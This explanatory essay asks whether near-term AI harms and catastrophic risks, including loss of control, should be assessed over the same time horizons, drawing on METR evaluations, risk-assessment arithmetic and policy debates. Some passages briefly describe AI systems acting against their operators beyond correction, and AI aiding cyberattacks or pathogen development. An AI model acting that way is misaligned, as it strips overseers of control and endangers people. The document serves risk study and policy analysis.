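# Shared or separate time horizons for near-term AI harms and catastrophic AI risks

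## What "near-term" and "long-term" mean in debates about AI risk

In debates about AI risk, "near-term" usually describes harm from systems that people already use or will use within a few years, such as discrimination by hiring software. "Long-term" usually describes catastrophes that far more capable systems might cause, up to human extinction. Since the 2010s, researchers have used these labels to classify problems and, quite often, other researchers.

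The labels matter in practice to anyone who assesses AI risk, whether in a ministry, an insurance firm or an AI company's safety team. An assessor might list a biased hiring tool, fraud with cloned voices, AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, an engineered pathogen and loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. The assessor has to specify a time period for each danger, because a probability means little without one. Fraud may well outrank an engineered pandemic over the next twelve months, but the order could reverse over twenty years.

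### Harm, risk and horizon

A harm is damage that people suffer, and a risk combines the chance of a harm with its size. The assessment horizon is the span of future years that the chance covers. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 5% over five years (1 − 0.99⁵) and about 26% over thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰). Two assessors who agree on the annual chance can publish figures that differ by a factor of about five because they use different horizons.

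An arrival date is the date by which an AI system first has a stated capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen. It affects the size of a risk but is not itself a risk. If the capability behind the imaginary catastrophe arrives only at the start of the eighth year, and there is no danger before then, the five-year figure drops to zero while the thirty-year figure drops only to about 21%. The arrival of a capability also does not fix the date of any harm, because somebody still has to obtain the system, decide to misuse it and get past any defences, which may take years or never happen.

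"Horizon" also has a separate meaning in AI research. A model's task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, the non-profit that introduced the measure, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then run a model on the same tasks, fit a curve relating its success to the human time, and find the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the set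 of tasks it then had.

A task time horizon is measured in hours of human labour on a test, whereas an assessment horizon is measured in calendar years. A task time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes does not mean that a model works alone for that long, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. Nor does it mean that the model can do any job a person does in that time, because most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. The figure is also not a forecast, although forecasters extend the trend in task time horizons to guess at arrival dates, which requires further assumptions.

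### Presentists and futurists

Two research communities grew up around the two labels. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists want to focus on AI that exists or soon will, and futurists on radically transformative AI that may come later. Baum dated the futurists to the field's first decades. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good warned of machines that would improve themselves and leave human intelligence far behind. The presentists emerged when early predictions of human-level AI failed. Most researchers then turned to narrow systems with practical uses, and many came to regard talk of general intelligence as bad for the field's reputation.

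Presentists and futurists began to quarrel in public in the mid-2010s. Machine learning had begun producing useful applications, which gave presentists more to study, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave futurists a large audience. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in 2016 that worry about an existential threat distracted people from the sexism and racism that developers were building into algorithms. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

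Baum's account of the motives on each side shows that the dispute had little to do with dates. Many futurists hold that future lives count as much as present ones. Since there may be a great many future lives, they conclude that even a small chance of AI ending humanity matters enormously, however distant. Many presentists are scientists who distrust claims that nobody can test. Baum (2016) had already argued that some actions help with both kinds of problem, so nobody needs to choose. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made a similar case in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that the two "seemingly separate communities" were wrong to see their subjects as disconnected, because research directions and policies chosen now could shape long-term outcomes, and people who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasting.

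That advice did not prevent the clash of 2023. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed it. Its four questions concerned machine-made propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilization.

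Researchers whose work the letter cited replied within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the signatories had addressed none of the harms already under way, and named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the surge in synthetic media and the concentration of power. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was a privilege some people did not have. The complaint was partly unfair. The signatories had raised propaganda in their first question, and had asked for watermarks on synthetic media (which Gebru and her co-authors welcomed) and for liability when AI causes harm. But they treated these issues as decisions still to be made, and described nobody whom AI had already hurt.

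In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined several hundred researchers and public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The statement gives no date for that risk. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, added that the world also faced immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use. The journal *Nature* objected in a June editorial whose headline urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editorial argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it and weakens the case for regulating the industry, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Someone who expected a catastrophe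 within five years could accept both objections, because neither depends on when it would happen.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the editors with a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They thought it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once, and noted that some close dangers, such as language models helping people to build weapons of mass destruction, are noticed only when somebody watches the newest systems. Their rule is a good reason to keep considering a danger, but it does not settle how to divide limited money and attention among dangers, which was much of what the critics cared about. Some people on both sides looked for a compromise. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (*TIME*, 2023) for discussing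 present harms as well, and in October the Future of Life Institute and the youth organisation Encode Justice published a joint letter asking for US policies against both present harms and emerging threats.

### Four dimensions under one label

Three years before that quarrel, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had examined how researchers defined the two labels and found that the definitions did not match. One author might define "near-term" by the date at which a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI has to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated four dimensions:

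- capabilities: whether the problem comes from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether society feels the effects at once or much further into the future;
- certainty: whether researchers understand the problem well or are speculating about it;
- extremity: whether the interest is in effects of every size or especially in very large ones.

Of the four dimensions, only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity describe the nature of the effects, and in Prunkl and Whittlestone's view they do more to explain why a researcher picks one problem over another. The dimensions are also connected, since anyone who studies very large effects usually has to accept some speculation. But each is a continuum, and a researcher's position can differ from one to the next.

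Prunkl and Whittlestone placed research groups on a chart with capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other. They put the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. They put most of their own research in the region for medium- to long-term effects of current and near-future systems, which they said the field had neglected because neither "near-term" nor "long-term" covered it. Their examples included how various sectors might look in five to ten years. Counted from 2020, that period is 2025 to 2030, so a good part of what they called medium-term is now the present.

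Their example of the confusion that the labels cause is a 2016 exchange between Bostrom and Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. Etzioni wanted to show that experts did not regard superhuman AI as a threat. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the professional association AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, on Etzioni's behalf, when "we" would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything beyond 25 years as past the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

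In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the survey did not test Bostrom's argument. They pointed out that Bostrom had written that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was close or that anyone could date one precisely. He claimed that superintelligence could have disastrous effects whenever it came and that preparation would take a long time. Etzioni had not asked the fellows about danger. Russell was among those who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was still worried. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's reasoning would also excuse people from thinking about the worst effects of climate change.

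In terms of the four dimensions, Etzioni used evidence about capabilities to counter an argument about extremity. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that he and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem so early, which no survey of dates could settle. Readers can also make the opposite mistake of taking Bostrom's argument as a warning that catastrophe is near. The argument gives an assessor a reason to keep superintelligence on the list, but it doesn't give a probability for the next ten years.

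### Five dangers on the four scales

The table places the assessor's five dangers on each dimension as of late 2026. Placing them takes judgement, and Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledged that it relies on assumptions about questions without good answers.

| Danger | Usual label | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Near-term | Systems in use today | Immediate for applicants; effects on inequality may last decades | High for the bias, lower for its lasting effects | Small in each case, large in total |
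| Voice-clone fraud | Near-term | Systems in use today | Immediate | High | Usually limited to the victim's losses |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Either | Today's models help attackers; a very large attack may need more | Possible in any year | High for AI's use in attacks, low for the worst damage | From a local outage to many deaths |
| Engineered pathogen | Long-term | Today's models supply some of the knowledge; practical barriers remain | Possible within years; effects could last a generation | Low | Up to a global pandemic |
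| Loss of control | Long-term | Probably beyond today's models, by an unknown margin | Possible within years; effects could be permanent | Low | Up to human extinction |

Only voice-clone fraud clearly fits its label, "near-term". Criminals use existing systems, victims lose money immediately, and nobody doubts that it happens.

The hiring tool also seems easy to classify until the assessor considers its impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* describes how algorithmic bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could reinforce one another until they lock in far more extreme inequality than today's. This is conjecture, and the evidence for it is much weaker than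 the evidence that biased tools exist. Even so, an assessor who labels the tool "near-term" and looks only three years ahead will count the rejected applicants but omit the careers that those rejections prevented.

Attacks on infrastructure are hard to classify as near-term or long-term because they range from everyday crime to possible disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, is a common reference on this subject. Summarizing the report, ASIS International notes that sellers in underground markets already offer ready-made AI attack tools and AI-generated ransomware. The danger is near-term in that the capabilities already exist, but its worst case is as extreme as the risks people usually call long-term.

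The pathogen is harder to classify as near-term or long-term because the main uncertainty is about the size of the risk rather than its timing. Inside Privacy, summarising the same report, describes substantial uncertainty about how much AI capabilities raise the real-world risk, given the practical barriers to making such a weapon. Calling the danger "long-term" presents that uncertainty as a claim about timing, and readers may then conclude that nothing can happen for decades.

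Of the risks labelled "long-term", loss of control now fits the label least. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's experts judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Testers had already stopped treating the risk as remote. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) on the summer of 2025 describes an evaluation of how far OpenAI's GPT-5, "or near-future models", posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November announces an aim to make the first industry-wide assessment of "near-term risk from loss of control". By late 2026 METR had also investigated how AI agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The decision to study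 a near-term risk is not evidence that the risk is high, but it does mean that "long-term" has become a poor guide to when the risk should be assessed.

### Cooperation without a shared date

People who classify the same risks differently can still agree on what to do about them. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the near-term and long-term communities use "incompletely theorized agreements", an idea from constitutional law in which parties agree on a practical measure without reconciling their reasons for it. They thought such agreements suitable when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent, and they cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as something these agreements had made possible.

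Stix and Maas gave several examples of AI policies that people with near-term and long-term concerns can both support. Someone who fears fraud and someone who fears the eventual open release of very advanced systems can both favour more caution in publishing research that others could misuse. Both groups can also support limits on military AI and measures against AI-made disinformation, whether to protect voters now or because a society that cannot agree on facts will cope badly with later dangers. Stix and Maas also argued from history that division is harmful. In their reading, nanotechnology researchers fell into a public dispute in the early 2000s and missed a chance to get politicians to engage with the technology's responsible development, whereas the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to concrete shared goals and helped to bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic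 Missile Treaty.

Stix and Maas conceded that such agreements can break without warning when AI changes, since nobody has worked out where the common ground ends. The parties may also settle early on one policy when further argument would have led them both to a better one. Or they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything. A more important limit for an assessor is that two people can support the same rule on publication without agreeing on any probability, whereas an assessment has to include a probability and the years it covers.

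Assessing two kinds of AI risk together does not by itself require using the same time period for both. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers the downstream impacts of AI and loss of control in separate parts of its chapter on risk assessment, which leaves open whether the same years should apply to both. People hold three main positions on that question.

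Some favour a single timeline, with every danger judged over the same years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes close to this. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that it looks ahead to 2030. The report selects "emerging risks" by their link to the most capable systems (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026), so it considers documented harms and uncertain catastrophes together.

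Others favour separate timelines, with present harms addressed first and catastrophic risks later. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on urgent harms because there is "plenty of time" to deal with superintelligence. It based that timing partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That claim has become harder to defend, because by late 2026 METR was reporting rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. This weakens the assurance about time, but not the case for dealing first with harms that people are already suffering.

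The remaining position is to drop the common timelines and estimate each danger separately, with its own capability threshold, arrival date and annual probability. This fits the table best, since no two of the five dangers have the same entries in all four columns. It also requires the most work, because the assessor needs evidence for every entry and cannot use one date for several dangers.

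## Whether catastrophic risks differ in kind from present harms

Two dangers differ in degree when one is larger, more likely or sooner than the other but the same method can measure both. They differ in kind when a method that works for one gives wrong or uninformative answers for the other. People who want to assess catastrophic AI risks separately from present harms usually say the two differ in kind. They argue that nobody can undo a catastrophe or learn from repeated cases of it, that rare outcomes account for most of the expected loss, that the evidence comes from models and judgement instead of incident counts, and that the remedies are different. Some of these arguments are much better than others.

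### Two dangers with equal expected deaths

In a hypothetical example, danger A kills 1,000 people every year, while danger B has a 0.01% chance each year of killing 10 million people and otherwise kills nobody. Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so both dangers have 1,000 expected deaths a year (1,000 × 1 for A and 10,000,000 × 0.0001 for B).

| | Danger A | Danger B |
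|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Annual chance of death for one person picked at random from 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 8 million |
| Chance that anybody dies this year | 100% | 0.01% |
| Deaths on record after ten years | About 10,000 | None, with 99.9% probability |
| Years of records needed for an even chance of seeing one event | Less than 1 | About 6,900 |

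The chance that B fails to happen ten times in a row is 99.9% (0.9999¹⁰). In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the record contains 10 million deaths, so the average is still about 10,000. An assessor who ranks dangers by recorded deaths will therefore almost always put A first and leave B off the list, although the two are equally deadly on average.

The second and third rows of the table differ only in what counts as the event. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) describe the same ambiguity in European law, which defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm. An AI system may be very unlikely to hurt somebody in any one interaction but almost certain to hurt somebody over a year. They warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever reading puts its product in a lower risk class.

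### Irreversibility

Present harms and catastrophic risks can both involve deaths, which are permanent, so irreversibility distinguishes the two only if it means more than loss of life. It usually means that humanity cannot recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10% of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never regain its full potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three permanent outcomes: extinction; a collapse that some people survive but after which they can never rebuild a viable civilization; and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over its long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it, perhaps while remaining alive and prosperous.

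By these definitions, Danger B is reversible. Ten million people are a little over 0.1% of the world's population, and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed more. The argument from irreversibility therefore separates existential risks from all other harms, including most catastrophes as well as present harms.

Anyone who claims that a danger crosses that line also has more to prove, because people live in many places and circumstances, and some can adapt even to extreme disruption. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for a separate argument at each step, from the first failure through its spread to the failure of every attempt at intervention, survival and recovery. For example, good evidence that AI could help somebody start a pandemic supports an early step but doesn't show that the last ones would follow.

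However, a count of expected deaths can entirely miss a permanent outcome that is a real possibility. Permanent disempowerment, for example, might kill nobody. An assessor who includes it needs a measure of lost control and lost options, and has to accept that nobody will be able to correct the estimate afterwards.

### Learning from repetition

Danger A happens every year, so investigators can compare cases, look for causes, try a remedy and see whether deaths fall. Suppose each year's lessons cut the next year's deaths by 10%. The toll over ten years drops from 10,000 to about 6,500. Danger B starts with the same expected toll, but if nobody can learn anything about B without suffering it, that toll stays at about 10,000.

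*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to superintelligent AI, arguing that if such a system does pose an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. That is true of any danger that can happen only once, but few of the catastrophes on an assessor's list are like that. Would-be attackers often fail, models misbehave in tests before release, and a small outbreak or a brief blackout can teach people about a large one. Danger B would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive to learn from it. How much people can learn in advance depends on whether a danger has such precursors and whether anybody records them.

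### Expected loss and rare outcomes

To find the expected loss from several dangers, an assessor multiplies the probability of each event by its severity and adds the results:

Expected loss = Σ P(E) × s(E)

A third hypothetical danger, C, has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people. It adds 8,000 expected deaths a year, four times as many as A and B together. A would cause all the deaths in 99.99% of years, yet it accounts for a tenth of the 10,000 deaths expected per year.

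The figure for C is very uncertain, which weakens what looks like a strong reason to treat rare catastrophes separately. Nobody could tell from experience whether the chance was one in ten million, one in a million or one in a hundred thousand. The total would be 2,800 expected deaths a year at the lowest probability and 82,000 at the highest, so the ranking of every other danger would depend on the number with the least evidence.

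The problem gets worse when the severity has no limit. The usual argument for work on existential risk, as given in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022), is that a very large loss makes even a slight reduction in a very small probability extremely valuable. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else and ends the discussion. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that dignity and other human rights are not quantities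 that a larger number can outweigh.

The comparison with Pascal is a sound objection to calculations that count an unlimited number of future people, but not to the one for Danger B, which counts only people alive at the time and comes to 1,000 a year. The objection about rights applies even to sums this small. If A's victims die because officials knowingly use a discriminatory system, and B's would die in an accident, many people will think A is the greater wrong regardless of the totals.

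Expected loss can also make an extreme danger look too small, because multiplying an appalling harm by a tiny probability can put it in the lowest risk class. Gasiola and colleagues call this the measure's "blind spot". They describe a "severity-first" approach, in which a regulator first decides which harms are grave enough to matter and only then spends money on estimating their probability. They read the EU's AI Act as implicitly working this way. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar identification in public places, regardless of how likely the harm is. That technology already exists, so a severity-first rule does not separate present dangers from future ones.

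In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend the risk management matrix that many companies use, which has likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. In their tentative version, discrimination by AI systems is extremely likely and has a lower impact than extinction, while runaway AI is unlikely and has a very high impact. Dangers A and B would occupy opposite corners of the matrix, which would show the difference that their shared figure of 1,000 hides. The dominance of rare outcomes is a good reason to report probability and severity separately, but it does not require two assessments.

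### Incident records and judgement

The best argument for a difference in kind is that a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence of how likely it is. Suppose that ten years pass without Danger B. Taking the observed rate as the probability gives an annual chance of zero. A cautious upper limit is the annual chance that would still leave a 5% chance of ten years without it, which is about 26%, from (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05. The same record is therefore compatible with both zero and 2.6 million expected deaths a year. Bringing the upper limit down to B's actual 0.01% would take about 30,000 years without it.

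A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible will estimate the annual chance of an incident at 1 in 12 after ten years without one. An assessor who starts at 1 in 10,000, using a Beta(1, 9999) prior, will end at 1 in 10,010. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 800 only because the assessors started with different priors, and for B the prior has to come from something other than incidents.

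In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem." They consider it especially serious for advanced AI because analysts may not know which events to assign probabilities to. A drug regulator who worries about liver damage knows what it looks like and mainly needs to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, some harmful events have already happened, some have only been imagined, and some are ones nobody has thought of yet.

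Carpenter and colleagues propose a repeated procedure for moving events out of that last group. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, then estimate each scenario's probability and cost, and decision-makers combine the results. The procedure has a precedent in US terrorism insurance. In 2024 the federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, an attack that has never happened. The programme specified the street corner, the wind and the amount of explosive. It did not ask how likely such an attack was, so the precedent supports estimates of severity much better than estimates of probability.

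Assessing present harms also takes judgement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators to consult records of past harm but warns that frequencies cannot express the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. It suggests subjective probabilities, which state how strongly an assessor believes something given what the assessor knows, and which can be given as a range. For example, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool seldom learns that software was responsible, so a count of complaints will be too low, and the tool's wider effects on society are expensive to trace.

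Even so, the two kinds of risk have to be estimated differently. Researchers can count cases of a present harm, then use judgement to correct and extend the count. They have no cases to count for a catastrophe that has never happened, so they must rely on judgement instead, and waiting longer will not change that within any useful period. Many dangers fall somewhere between the two.

### Remedies

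The remedy for an AI harm depends more on how the harm comes about than on how large it is, although some remedies for present harms, such as audits for racial bias, will not stop a pathogen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether the AI does damage by succeeding or by failing, and whether the causal path is simple or complex. It then matches measures to these dimensions. A company can guard against intentional harm by checking who its customers are and protecting its models from theft, while investigators can address accidents by analysing the causes of incidents.

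Chin classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as deliberate human misuse of a capable model. Voice-clone fraud fits the same description, so checks on customers could help against both. The fraud has less in common with a biased hiring tool, which is usually an accident, although people call both near-term harms.

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) makes a similar case for regulation and gives several examples of controls that address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Red teaming, in which a company pays people to attack its own model, can show whether the model produces abuse, how much dangerous information it contains and how easily users can manipulate it. Government screening before release can catch either kind of problem. Liability for accidents encourages careful testing in general,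 and rules on the ownership and governance of AI companies can discourage a race to release unsafe models. Tokson and colleagues accept that many uses of AI still need their own rules.

They were too optimistic in seeing little reason to think that work on one category of risk would impede work on another. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the open release of models make sense as protection against an uncontrollable system but may reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. Swoboda and colleagues, who defend attention to existential risk, acknowledge that removing biased and toxic material from training data may do little against existential dangers. An assessor can therefore expect many shared controls during development, fewer once a system is in use, and a few cases in which a measure against one danger worsens another.

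### The case against a sharp boundary

If the same systems and even the same failures produce both present harms and catastrophic risks, perhaps the boundary between them is a mistake. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend that view by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They judge a concept by whether it explains what unites the field's typical research and whether using it helps reduce harm. They favor the "Safety Conception", which counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The main rival is the "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mostly to catastrophic harm from future systems.

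Their explanatory argument is that present harms and catastrophic risks overlap in both research methods and causes. Most technical work on safety uses existing models, and methods for making models robust, steering them with human feedback or interpreting their internal workings are not specific to catastrophes. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because of what its training data contains. Some proposed catastrophes, such as AI that permanently deprives people of political power by undermining democracy, are larger versions of harms that other researchers already study.

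Their practical argument is that a research community that sets priorities by expected reduction in harm can fund any promising project, while one that admits only catastrophic risks will rule out some good projects from the start. The second community will also exclude experts on present harms from political discussion, and its researchers will have to claim that their results on today's models apply to future ones. That claim is sometimes doubtful, and it is unrelated to the quality of the results.

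Someone worried about catastrophe may object that the broader community would neglect it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it reduced harm more effectively than other work. They suspect it would not be more effective, and argue that in that case a community devoted to catastrophe would leave people less safe than the broader one would.

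This is a good argument for putting both kinds of work in the same departments, conferences and funding programmes, but it helps less with measurement. "Expected reduction in harm" requires a common scale, and such a scale may settle little. In the example, A and B tie on expected deaths, but a funder still has to decide how much to trust the figure for B. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also concede that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, so the continuity they describe is incomplete.

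Severity does not give a clear boundary either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, used a five-point scale from negligible to catastrophic, with a top level for harms such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage. Danger B is catastrophic by that standard but falls far short of the threshold in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. Researchers chose both thresholds, and an assessor does not need new methods when an estimate rises from 900,000 deaths to 1.1 million. The only real break on the scale is between disasters humanity can recover from and those it cannot, and it may be impossible to tell beforehand which kind a disaster would be.

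### How present harms could accumulate into catastrophe

A more radical reply is that present harms are among the causes of catastrophe. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen borrow the idea of an existential risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens people's ability to respond to one, even if it would not threaten humanity's future by itself. War between great powers is the standard example, since it might lead to the use or invention of terrible weapons.

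Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that documented effects of AI already work in this way, without AI of human-level general ability. Rivalry between states over AI could discourage safety precautions, obstruct international cooperation and make armed conflict more likely. Technology companies can resist government regulation. When Australia proposed making platforms pay for news in 2021, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Surveillance gives states more power over their citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these as plausible causal links and do not measure how much any of them raises the risk.

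*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Ord assumes this form when he defines an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event". In the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions interact and gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

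Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with the "perfect storm MISTER", a scenario set in 2040 in which several problems combine, none of which threatens human survival on its own. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. By 2040, fabricated media have ruined public debate, household devices are open to attack, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. Governments cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

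Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread, but the world's economies survived it, so it does not show that such a crisis can become irreversible. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, arguing that their complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems that look for critical thresholds, but leaves setting those thresholds to later work. The scenario describes a possible path to catastrophe but does not estimate its probability.

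Accumulation would change the assessment in the invented example. Suppose that each year in which nobody deals with Danger A raises the annual chance of Danger B by 0.001 percentage points, so that it climbs from 0.01% in the first year to 0.019% in the tenth. B's expected deaths over the decade would then be 14,500 instead of 10,000. The extra 4,500 result from neglecting A, but an assessor who studies the two dangers separately will not attribute them to A. They will probably not appear in any incident record either, because the chance that B does not happen in those ten years is still more than 99.8%.

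Accumulative risk also complicates the argument about remedies. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against decisive catastrophes. For accumulative ones, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. These remedies differ sharply, but both address existential risk, and the second would involve monitoring present harms.

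### Whether distant risks are too speculative to plan for

Sceptics accept that the evidence for catastrophe is different and conclude that it is too weak to act on. Richards and colleagues favour forecasting AI's near-term development but argue that the unknowns grow exponentially as one looks further ahead, until planning becomes impractical. They do not rule out extinction by AI, but think it would probably require either a fully automated economy, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, or autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction. They describe each step towards either as a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They compare the danger to an asteroid strike, a known existential risk on which the world spends little. They support some research on the risk from AI but oppose treating it as a global priority.

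Müller and Spielkamp object in particular to the probabilities assigned to superintelligence. Probabilities for coin flips come from repeated trials, whereas these come from polling experts about something unprecedented. Müller and Spielkamp argue that formal calculations with such figures make ignorance look like precision and appeal to powerful people because they look neutral. AlgorithmWatch nonetheless takes long-term risks seriously. Müller and Spielkamp suggest that civilization could collapse if human rights violations erode democracy, governments lose the ability to coordinate, and humanity then fails to deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

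That comparison is itself a subjective judgement about something that has never happened. It is reasonable, but it shows that critics of expert polls also have to rely on judgement once they consider long-term dangers. Their criticism is an argument against false precision, which assessors can avoid by publishing a range. If B's annual chance could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%, the assessor should report between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths a year.

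A deeper weakness of the argument from growing unknowns is that sceptics who call the risk distant are also making a forecast. If nobody can forecast AI far ahead, nobody can be confident that a dangerous system is far away. The comparison with asteroids is also weak, because the chance of a large impact is about the same every year, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe may change quickly as the technology does. People also do plan for asteroids. Astronomers catalogue the large ones that come near the Earth, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small one to test whether this could change the asteroid's course.

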